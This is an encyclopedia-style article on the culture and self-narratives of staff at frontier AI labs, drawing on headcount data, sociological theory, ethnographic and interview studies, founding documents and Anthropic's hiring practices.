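# Organisational culture and self-narratives among staff at frontier AI labs

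## The labs, their staff and the sources on life inside them

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current ability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm; Meta's AI group; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. People at these companies often say that their work will cure disease or end most jobs, that it might kill everyone, and that it is better if they do it than if others do.

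A self-narrative is a story people tell themselves and others about what their work is, why they do it and where it leads. Mission rhetoric is the company's official language about its purpose, which it uses in hiring, meetings and public statements. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives its legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Organisational culture is broader than either, covering the shared assumptions, habits and unwritten rules that shape how people in an organisation behave. It can differ from the rhetoric, as when staff recite the mission but behave like staff at any other software company, or plan their lives around a mission they joke about.

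A few terms recur in nearly all of these stories. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. Neither term has an agreed test, so two colleagues who both expect AGI soon may expect different things. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and to keep doing so as they grow more capable. Equity is pay in the form of company shares or rights to them, which employees usually earn over several years (vesting). It matters here because people who warn about a technology may also own part of the company that builds it.

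### How large the labs are

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's size is less certain. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. In July, Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026), an organisation chart for the news site The Information, still gave roughly 4,500. Either the hiring had hardly begun by then or the number was out of date, and the December figure could be well above it. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta report staff totals for the whole company, from which the size of their AI groups can't be determined.

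The growth behind these numbers is easier to establish. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* records the headcounts of both companies in 2023, when they were small enough for most people to know each other. *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), a memoir by the engineer Calvin French-Owen, covers the middle of the period. He joined in May 2024 and left about a year later.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
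|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 | Pasricha |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 | Pasricha |
| May 2024 | | a little over 1,000 | *Reflections on OpenAI* |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | | EconoTimes |
| Mid-2025 | | over 3,000 | *Reflections on OpenAI* |
| March 2026 | | about 4,500 | Fortune |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 | | EconoTimes |

At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had therefore been there for less than two years, even if nobody had left. After a year at OpenAI, French-Owen was among the longest-serving 30% of its staff. This makes it hard to describe "the culture" of either company, because even an accurate account by someone who left in 2023 may describe a company that most current staff never saw. French-Owen also thought that the longer people had been at OpenAI, the more they saw it as a research lab or a non-profit for good, while newer colleagues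 had other goals.

The labs have small staffs relative to their revenue and spending. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the twelve months to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. In a comparison of ten large American companies in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), only the chipmaker Nvidia had a higher figure, at $7.2 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure.

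### Who does what

In his memoir, French-Owen divides OpenAI into research, applied (the people who build products) and go-to-market (sales and marketing). He warns that these groups work to such different timetables that there is "no single OpenAI experience". General claims about what people at the labs believe call for the same caution.

Pretraining researchers work on the first and usually the largest stage of making a model, in which it learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. Most ideas start as small experiments, and researchers combine the promising ones in a bigger run. At full scale, the job becomes more like keeping a vast network of computers working together despite strange faults. Job titles such as "research scientist" and "research engineer" reflect this mix of research and engineering. After pretraining, other researchers train the model to follow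 instructions, reason and use tools. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary from early 2025, stresses how few people can do this work. It reports that an unnamed technologist once told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, was arguing that these employees hold unusual power, so the number is better evidence of how insiders talk about themselves than of how many people have the skill.

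Engineers build the systems that train the models and the products that use them. They can outnumber the researchers on a project, even at a company known as a research lab. The team that built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two go-to-market staff and a product manager. Many of OpenAI's engineers had come from Meta, and French-Owen thought OpenAI resembled Meta in its early years.

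Some safety staff study alignment, some test new models for dangerous abilities, and some build the filters and monitoring that catch misuse. At OpenAI, French-Owen saw more attention to practical risks, such as self-harm, hate speech and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI that seeks power. He worked on a product, and someone on an alignment team might have judged the balance differently. Still, people who work on safety do not necessarily work on extinction risk. Policy staff deal with governments and help write the rules for how customers may use the models. Product and sales staff turn the models into products and sell them, and according to the Financial Times they were likely to make up a good part of OpenAI's new hires.

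Contractors, who belong to none of these groups, write example answers, rank a model's replies and label data, including violent and sexual material that the model must learn to recognise. Labs commonly hire them through other firms, and the work ranges from well-paid tasks for doctors and lawyers to piecework in poor countries. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and sexual material for OpenAI, through the outsourcing firm Sama, for less than $2 an hour. Contractors seldom appear in the labs' own stories. In his memoir, French-Owen thanks some thirty colleagues by name and credits OpenAI's "human data" team, but doesn't mention the people who produced the data. Figures for revenue per employee also leave out labellers on other firms' payrolls.

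### Three ideas from sociology

Sociologists were studying the gap between what organisations profess and what their members do long before AI companies existed. John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the standard account in a 1977 article on institutionalised organisations. They argued that organisations adopt many of their policies, offices and job titles because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Following those policies to the letter would often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the formal structure for show, let the work go on separately, and avoid checking too closely whether the two match. This separation is called decoupling. For example, a company may have a risk review that every product must pass before launch, but the team fills it in after the launch date is fixed. Nobody in this example has to be lying, and the person who wrote the review policy may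 believe in it entirely.

Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (1992) is based on fieldwork at a large American technology company, which he called "Tech" to disguise it. Managers there gave few direct orders. They used speeches, workshops and slogans to shape what engineers believed and felt about the company, so that engineers would drive themselves. Kunda called this normative control, meaning control through people's beliefs and identity instead of through orders or pay for results. For example, an engineer might come in on Saturday without being asked because she thinks of herself as someone who cares about the project. The engineers Kunda studied could speak the company's language with conviction in one setting and make fun of it in the next. Because normative control depends on real belief, evidence that lab staff mean what they say about the mission does not rule out that the mission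 is also a way of managing them.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving (exit) or by staying and objecting (voice). An engineer who thinks a model is being released too early can take a job at a rival or post a criticism on the company's internal chat. Hirschman saw that if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Yet a complaint carries more force when the person making it could plausibly leave. Researchers at frontier labs have rival employers nearby, so both effects should be strong there. For Hirschman, loyalty holds people back from leaving and gives their objections time to work. Self-narratives can strengthen that loyalty, because someone who believes that the outcome for humanity depends on their company has a reason to stay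 that an ordinary job does not supply.

### How outsiders know what happens inside

The best evidence about a company's culture would come from a researcher who spent a year observing its office. Academic fieldwork of this kind on AI researchers exists but is scarce, partly because companies decide whom to let in. The wider literature on AI companies relies mainly on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry who work on the fairness, safety or privacy of AI. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work. The review found that awareness of responsible AI had grown while training and organisational support lagged behind. That looks like decoupling, though interviews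 mostly record what practitioners say about their employers, and those who want more support have good reason to mention it. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research. The studies cover AI companies in general, so their findings apply to frontier labs only by analogy.

Journalists learn more about life inside the labs, usually by promising not to name their sources. Anonymity protects people who could lose their jobs, but readers cannot tell whether a source witnessed the events or holds a grudge. Press coverage also favours conflict, because contented staff have little reason to call a reporter. Leaks are also common. French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally, though he could not tell outsiders in detail what he was working on.

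His memoir is fairly typical of the genre. It is full of small facts that no press office would volunteer, such as that three or four rival prototypes of Codex existed before the company settled on one. But he had little reason to be harsh. He had been unsure about leaving, left on good terms and thought he might return, and he wrote that everyone he had met there was trying to do the right thing.

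Resignation letters tend to lean the other way, because their writers thought something was wrong enough to leave over and want readers to agree. Confidentiality duties limit what leavers can write, as do non-disparagement agreements in some cases, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. The letters also come from a minority of leavers. French-Owen guessed that about 70% of the departures of OpenAI's leaders happened because their jobs had changed beyond recognition as the company grew, which is a reason not to read every departure as a protest. Stayers, who are most of the workforce, publish least of all.

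Lawsuits force the disclosure of emails and testimony that people never meant to make public, such as the OpenAI founders' early correspondence in Musk's suit against the company. But lawyers choose which passages to put before a judge, and they are interested in founders and executives, so court records contain little about the everyday work of ordinary engineers.

Companies also publish evidence about themselves. Staff surveys can reach people who never write memoirs, but the employer picks the questions and decides whether to release the results, and employees may doubt that their answers are anonymous. A share prospectus is more constrained, because American law makes a company liable for misleading investors. Readers can still describe the same prospectus very differently. Fried wrote that Anthropic wanted every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz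 (2026), a blogger who thinks those risks are grave, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the prospectus, that it mentioned them only briefly. He described Anthropic as trying to claim a big mission and "also sound as much as possible like a normal company". The two descriptions are compatible. A company has legal reasons to list a danger whether or not its staff worry about it, so the warning is weak evidence of what they believe. Its brevity is somewhat better evidence of how Anthropic wanted to look to shareholders.

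Almost every source is biased, so a claim deserves more weight when people with opposed interests make it, for instance when a contented former employee and an angry one describe the same habit. Comparisons between companies need even more care. OpenAI has had years of leaks, lawsuits and press attention, and there may be fewer bad stories about a rival only because fewer people were looking for them.

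There are four competing accounts of what the stories do inside the labs. The first is that the mission is sincere and guides the work. The second is that the labs are ordinary fast-growing technology companies, where the grand talk has little to do with daily work. The third is that talk of salvation and extinction serves the companies by attracting money, recruits and political influence. The fourth is that the belief is sincere and that this is the problem, because people who are convinced that the technology is coming, and that it is safest in their own hands, race to build it.

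## What ethnographers have found among AI researchers

### What counts as real work

The best-known fieldwork inside AI laboratories began in the 1980s. The American anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years in labs that built expert systems, programs designed to imitate a specialist, such as a doctor, by applying rules about the field. She sat in on meetings, watched people work and asked them what they were doing. She had grown up around the profession, since her father founded Stanford's computer science department. Forsythe died in 1997, and colleagues collected her essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001).

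One of the essays, *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), is about how selectively Forsythe's subjects used the word "work". When she asked researchers what their work was, they talked about solving problems, designing systems and writing code. They left out other tasks that she saw them spend much of the day on, such as meetings, email, grant proposals, supervising students and keeping the computers running, and she called such omissions "deletions". The researchers knew they did these tasks, and the lab would have stopped without them, but they did not regard them as real work.

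The deletions mattered because the same people had to find out how other experts worked. The developer, or "knowledge engineer", would usually interview one expert, ask for a commentary on some sample problems and turn the answers into if-then rules. Few developers thought they needed to watch the expert on the job. But experts leave things out too. A doctor explaining a diagnosis may not mention what she noticed in the patient's manner, or the colleague she phones when she is unsure, so neither would get into the program. Expert systems often did well on standard cases and then failed abruptly on slightly unusual ones, which developers called falling off the "knowledge cliff". They considered this a technical fault, but Forsythe thought their own unexamined idea of work had helped to cause it.

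Her diagnosis is open to dispute. People who have to express everything as formal rules have a practical reason to focus on knowledge that fits into rules, whatever they believe about knowledge in general. James Fleck, a British scholar of technology, challenged her picture of the engineers in print, and the book includes both his response and her reply. Observation was not a sure remedy either. Forsythe later worked on a program for explaining migraine to patients, and although the project used ethnographers, she concluded that the program still reflected doctors' ideas of what patients ought to know.

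Much of what Forsythe's subjects left out is what sociologists call articulation work, or "work to make work work". For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who study how to make AI systems fair. Most had taken part in a project that was supposed to combine computer science with other disciplines. They engaged with social questions to some extent, but writing proposals, finding staff, obtaining data and producing papers for their own field left little room for it. The tasks that Forsythe's subjects did not count can therefore determine which research gets done.

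Today's frontier models do not depend on hand-written rules, so the knowledge cliff does not apply to them in any simple way, but the habit of leaving things out probably persists. Early studies covered by Deng and colleagues found that AI practitioners saw data labelling as low-prestige and handed it to outside vendors with little oversight, though some teams have since revised labellers' pay and offered them mental health support. French-Owen says nothing about the people who produced OpenAI's "human data", which looks like the same kind of deletion. Similarly, a researcher who says AI now does "nearly all" of their work may be counting only the code.

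### Religious hopes and the culture of AI safety

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci studied the hopes of AI researchers, largely through popular works by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a few others. He found that these works share the plot of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, people now have frail bodies and frustrated hopes, but a decisive break is coming, after which they will live on in a new form in a perfected world. In the religious texts, God brings about the break and gives the dead new bodies, while in the AI works, machine intelligence outgrows ours and people survive by copying their minds into computers. Geraci also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and he argued that such visions help the field by bringing it prestige and money.

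The resemblance is striking, but it's hard to know how much to conclude from it. A forecast can have the shape of a religious story and still be correct. Moravec and Kurzweil were also writing for the public, and two famous enthusiasts are a poor guide to their colleagues. People who have never worked in a lab use religious language about AI too. *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns, 2026), an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of AI, notes that an Uber driver who gets a good customer may feel "blessed by the algorithm". Similar talk among researchers may therefore reveal little that is particular to them.

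People can also be willing to build these systems without any such grand narrative. In *Algorithms and Automation*, an anthropologist describes data scientists in Moscow, nearly all of whom considered themselves minor players in the global knowledge economy. They were still quite happy to help hand social and economic processes over to machines. Their example doesn't show whether a grand narrative makes people work harder or faster.

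In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday on the epistemic culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied a community with closer ties to the frontier labs. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. They analysed four sites where this culture takes shape, rather than a sample of individuals. The sites were online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research itself, and prize competitions. All four owe much to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time) and to longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority).

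Ahmed and her co-authors' main finding was that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might discover AI risk on a forum, take career advice from people who met there, win a prize judged by established members, and then join a lab whose papers the forum discusses. They thought that moral convictions and factual claims had fused in this culture, so that outsiders need to understand the convictions to evaluate the claims.

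If a hundred safety researchers at different labs all expect superintelligence soon, and most of them came through the same forums and fellowships, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements would be. The finding does not show that the claims are false, since most sciences recruit people who find their assumptions plausible, and oncologists also share conferences and prizes.

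### The people whose job is to raise concerns

A separate group of studies deals with staff who are supposed to make AI products fair, safe or otherwise responsible. Sanna Ali and three colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen such staff at technology companies and found a gap between the companies' ethics policies and their practice. The interviewees described three obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, so an ethical objection close to a launch looked like a delay. Managers rewarded whatever they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Companies also kept reorganising their teams, which broke the ties that staff without formal authority depended on to know whom to ask and to have favours to call in. Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

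David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023) asked a wider group of software engineers what worried them about their own work, without giving them a list of ethical principles. They collected 115 survey responses and conducted 21 interviews with people on five continents, some of them at non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. The concerns ranged from ordinary bugs to military uses and surveillance, and a few engineers doubted that their industry should exist. Their employers' incentives and fear for their own positions often stopped them from acting, even when they were fairly powerful for ordinary employees. They could raise concerns, which Hirschman called "voice", but doing so rarely changed anything. Widder and his colleagues concluded that teaching engineers to notice ethical problems is of limited use unless they also gain the power to act, preferably together.

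Both studies have the usual weakness of interviews with employees, but the findings in the larger literature are similar. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible-AI work less support than building and releasing AI systems. Responsible-AI teams were understaffed, and some of the jobs were insecure. Practitioners took on duties beyond their formal roles to keep the work going, which was a cause of burnout according to many of the studies. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies.

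There are also signs of improvement. In one of the reviewed studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is better evidence of change than most of the literature offers, because other comparisons over time usually involve different people at different companies. Recent studies also describe dedicated roles, internal audits and compulsory checklists, although some practitioners who fill in the checklists worry that they are only a formality.

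For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs, from start-ups to large companies, and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They asked about public participation, meaning ways for ordinary people to influence how AI systems are designed. Interviewees liked the idea and thought it would make AI better for society. But it cost a lot, the few existing efforts were scattered within companies, and no one had a reason to be open about them. Participants got no power over any decision. The researchers chose interviewees partly for their existing interest in participation or responsible AI, which makes the result more convincing, because people who wanted participation to work reported that it had achieved little.

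It is uncertain how far these findings apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher with offers from two rival labs can object more freely than most of the engineers Widder studied. But the obstacles that Ali and her colleagues described could easily be worse at a company that releases models every few months and triples its staff in a year.

### Why frontier labs are missing from the research

In their review of publications up to August 2025, Deng and colleagues say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next, because the speed and stakes of these labs' work may produce problems that older technology companies don't have. Most of the studies they reviewed are about earlier kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applicants or predict a patient's risk, and they say it is unclear whether the findings hold for generative AI. They would like ethnographers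 to spend long periods with AI teams, but admit that getting access to staff remains a serious obstacle.

Ethnographers sometimes gain access to AI labs, but usually not frontier ones. Yung-Hsuan Wu (2024) followed an AI lab in Belgrade from October to December 2023, visiting twice in person and joining other meetings online. The lab, part of a non-governmental organisation that trains diplomats, was working on a tool for summarising conferences. Wu argued that an observer in the room can record the options a team considers and rejects, which later interviews and documents miss. That is a good reason to want an observer at a frontier lab. Interviews can reach many more people. Gallagher's *AI Through the Experts' Eyes* draws on more than 100 interviews with AI scientists and practitioners, but it focuses mainly on how they write about and communicate their research.

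Forsythe described one reason AI researchers are difficult to study. Anthropologists traditionally had more power than the people they studied. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Studying Those Who Study Us*, those who moved into laboratories had less power than their subjects and depended on them in some ways. A frontier lab today can turn an ethnographer away, insist on confidentiality, or offer her a job at several times her university salary.

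Most academic evidence about the culture of AI companies comes from firms other than frontier labs or from research done without inside access. Studies of ethics staff mainly cover ordinary technology companies, and work on hopes and beliefs relies heavily on public books, forums and competitions. Both are useful for forming hypotheses about frontier labs, but neither can establish what a pretraining researcher at one of them thinks of her job.

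### What lab researchers said off the record

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", interviews members of the AI community and goes to their parties and conferences. She described one of her projects to Zershaaneh Qureshi on 4 June 2026, for a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on the risks of AI. Sun held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with individual researchers from frontier labs, some of them friends and others acquaintances or strangers. She asked about AI, its effects on the world, and how optimistic or pessimistic they were.

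Sun asked researchers what advice they would give to a normal 17-year-old. She specified someone from a random American state who gets Bs at school and doesn't think about AI much, so that they wouldn't imagine a brilliant young programmer. Almost everyone said they had no idea. They said it was a scary time, that they did not expect many jobs to be left for such a person, and that people that age were caught in a painful transition. Sun heard this from libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics, and from researchers who disagreed with each other about AI. Whatever they thought of the long run, the great majority of people she knew in the industry expected AI to displace workers on a large scale within a few years.

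Sun then asked why they were building it. She said she probably wouldn't build it herself if she thought it would put millions out of work and had perhaps a 10% chance of killing everyone, a belief she described as not uncommon at the labs. The most common answer was that the benefits would be worth it. AI would cure all diseases and perhaps end ageing, goods would become very cheap, and people could live on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and spend their time with family and friends. This future resembles the one Geraci described, though the researchers Sun spoke to expected trouble on the way and thought getting there depended on doing the job well.

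Many also believed that someone would build AGI whatever they did. A worried researcher at Anthropic could reason that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. This belief easily led people to think it was better to be involved and make the technology safer, and just as easily to want a financial stake in the outcome. Some talked, often half in jest, about escaping a "permanent underclass". A few influential people in the wider AI community told Sun that they were indifferent to whether humans stayed in charge, or would even prefer AI to be in charge, but she did not think this was common at the labs.

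The same person could hold all of the common motives, so it is difficult to tell from an interview which of them drives their decisions. Someone who joined for the equity has good reason to find the argument about inevitability persuasive, and may not know which motive came first.

Sun has not said how many researchers she interviewed or how she chose them, and nobody else can check the conversations. The answer she quotes to the question about the 17-year-old is her summary of what most people told her, and asking about a teenager with no particular advantages invites a gloomy reply. Her interviewees are also experts on AI, not labour markets. Still, the interviews have an advantage over nearly all the other available evidence, because the researchers had little reason to repeat fears about jobs that were only marketing. They were speaking privately to someone their employer had not chosen,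 and they could not expect unattributed comments to win investors or recruits.

Sun had also written that "doomer", a word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, was the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. When Qureshi asked how that fitted with company leaders who openly discuss catastrophe, Sun said she had mainly meant investors and start-ups. People there tend to believe that technology is what makes the world richer and fairer, and they see a doomer as someone who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Some founders now make a show of their lack of caution, which Sun calls "vice signalling". The start-up Mechanize advertises that it will automate all human labour, and another, Cluely, used the slogan "Cheat on everything". Sun thinks this mainly affects impressionable young people, who avoid careful work because it looks timid.

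The label "doomer" carries less stigma inside the labs, according to Sun, because many people it could describe work there. Technical safety research has a good deal of status among AI researchers, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have been among the loudest in warning about AI. Most of those who make models more capable also want them to be aligned, and an unaligned model is hard to sell. Sun was more worried about journalism and policy, where the pay is much lower and colleagues may mock anyone who takes extinction seriously. Young people who are frightened of AI may therefore find more respect for that fear, and better pay, at AI companies than almost anywhere else.

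## The view that the mission is sincere and guides the work

Many of the researchers Sun interviewed feared what AI would do to other people but built it anyway. One explanation is that their stated reasons are sincere. On this view, most people at the frontier labs believe in the mission, and that belief affects whom they hire, what research they do and when they hold a model back. These two claims need separate evidence, because someone can fully believe in the mission and still have no influence on when a model is released.

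### The founding stories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. After Google bought the company in 2014, Hassabis said its main mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", and he compared it to the Apollo programme, according to IBTimes UK. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described much the same aim, which was to answer the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence. He promised to work responsibly and mentioned safety research, but he presented AI mainly as a way to do science and did not give its dangers as the reason for the company. The work he listed for that year partly fits this account. DeepMind had won an international contest to predict the shapes of proteins, which a company interested only in selling advertising would be unlikely to attempt,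 but it had also helped users of Google's app store find more relevant apps.

OpenAI's founders worried about who would build human-level AI first. Their founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, no shareholders and a plan to share any patents with the world. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, found it hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help or damage society, and thought nobody could predict when it would arrive. They therefore wanted a leading research institution to exist by then that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

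The text on OpenAI's website has changed since 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the founders' hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the press release on the day it came out, has the same words. The sentence on OpenAI's site now ends "as possible". The change may only tidy a clumsy phrase, but anyone who judges the founders by the current page will miss that they mentioned safety in that sentence.

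In 2018 OpenAI turned the story into commitments by publishing its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI, but would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter expresses concern about a race late in AGI's development that would leave no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would therefore stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

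Few companies have promised to help a competitor win, so OpenAI's clause is good evidence that the people who wrote it were serious. It also gave OpenAI wide discretion, since the company would decide whether a rival shared its values and would settle the details case by case. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, still cites the clause as one way the company's structure discouraged racing.

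*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omitted the Charter's promise to step aside. OpenAI's chief executive wrote instead that he expected periods of working with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website with the promise intact after the new principles came out, so the company has not openly withdrawn it, though that does not show whether anyone there still feels bound by it. The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings also became vaguer. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the 2024 version was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety.

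Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. The legal purpose in its 2026 prospectus is still close to the one in its 2021 incorporation papers, which Willison (2026) quotes in a second post.

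A company that starts this way defines itself partly against a rival. According to The Information's profile of Dario Amodei, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), he has long worried that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Some people at Anthropic joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's nickname.

### The argument for building in order to steer

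The same profile gives Amodei's estimate that AI has a 25% chance of turning out very badly. A person who believes that and builds AI for a living needs a reason, and Anthropic has set out its reason at greater length than any other lab. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. How it turns out depends partly on who builds it and how careful they are.
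3. Only those at the frontier can study the systems that matter, set standards that rivals copy, and get a proper hearing from governments.
4. So careful people should build it, even if they would prefer the world to go more slowly.

The case for inevitability in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as companies spend more computing power on training them. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked out these laws in 2019. If progress depends mostly on computing power, it depends mostly on money, and somebody will spend it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In a post on 30 November 2026, he added that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and AI's benefits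 would be so great. Fore (2026) reports the post in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*.

Even if all of this is right, the argument has a gap, because a founder chooses whether to add one more well-funded lab, not whether AI will exist. Another lab may bring AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. *Core views* acknowledges that research meant to make AI safer could speed up the release of dangerous systems, and calls the trade-off "a balancing act".

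The case for careful builders also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. *Core views* describes three possibilities. If alignment is easy, nearly any competent lab can manage it, and Anthropic admits that the stakes of its own work would then be much lower. If alignment is impossible, a careful lab will fail like any other, and it can help most by gathering proof and raising the alarm. The case is strongest in between, where a careful lab could succeed at alignment but a careless one would fail. Anthropic did not claim to know which possibility is true, but wrote that it should act as though the pessimistic one might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise.

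Anthropic argues that safety research needs the largest models because the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods do not work on small models, including its own Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Others may stop working as models grow. OpenAI likewise stated in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but it is less clear that they need to own them, since outside researchers could do some of the same work if the labs gave them access.

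Evidence from a frontier model can also reach people whom a theoretical paper would not. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, as proof that the risks to banks and critical infrastructure had become undeniable. It is awkward that Anthropic had to build the model to give this warning, but if other companies were going to have similar models within months, the world was probably better off learning of the danger from a company that restricted access, as Anthropic did.

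Amodei calls influence over rivals the "race to the top". He tells new hires to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. By his account, after five such explanations the other company gets sick of hearing it and sets up a team to do the same. The evidence is mostly his own testimony, but the public record is consistent with it. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safety measures to a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments and outside researchers were also pressing for such policies at the time, so it is hard to say how much the recruits' explanations contributed.

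The promise of influence over governments can also attract recruits. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls deciding to join when a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington trusted him.

The argument that careful people should build AI leaves open who counts as careful. OpenAI's founders had themselves in mind in 2015. In 2021, Anthropic's founders decided that OpenAI's leaders did not qualify. Nolan reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Anyone who thinks they are more responsible than their competitors can use the same argument, and most people who start an AI company probably do.

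Anyone who sincerely makes the argument should also state when they would stop, since otherwise the argument would justify building under any circumstances. Anthropic's version has a stopping point. *Core views* suggests that if alignment looked nearly hopeless, the company might put its efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither statement specifies what evidence would be enough, and the people who would judge it work for the company.

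Critics also object to the idea of responsibility behind the argument. A forum user called kouteiheika mockingly quoted a passage in which Anthropic describes its position as "a calculated bet" that having safety-focused labs at the frontier is better than the alternative. The commenter asked what was safe about working with the American military, and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology for themselves. On that view, a lab's caution with its models is part of the problem because it keeps the models in a few hands.

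### How Anthropic passes the mission on

Unlike founders who left another company over safety, someone who joins their lab five years later needs reminding why the founders left. Anthropic is the best-documented case of how a lab does this, partly because its chief executive often talks about it.

The mission's influence at Anthropic starts with hiring. Every candidate has a culture interview, which only employees nominated for the task may conduct. Axios' *Scoop*, from August 2026, reported that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but no full script. They also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced. Anthropic's *Join the team*, the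 recruitment page that applicants see beforehand, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions".

Two former employees told Axios that the question about the stock was not always part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, place it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that the company had some form of culture interview from the first day. If these accounts are right, Anthropic added the question to an existing interview as its shares were becoming very valuable, perhaps because managers had begun to worry about candidates who came for the shares. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

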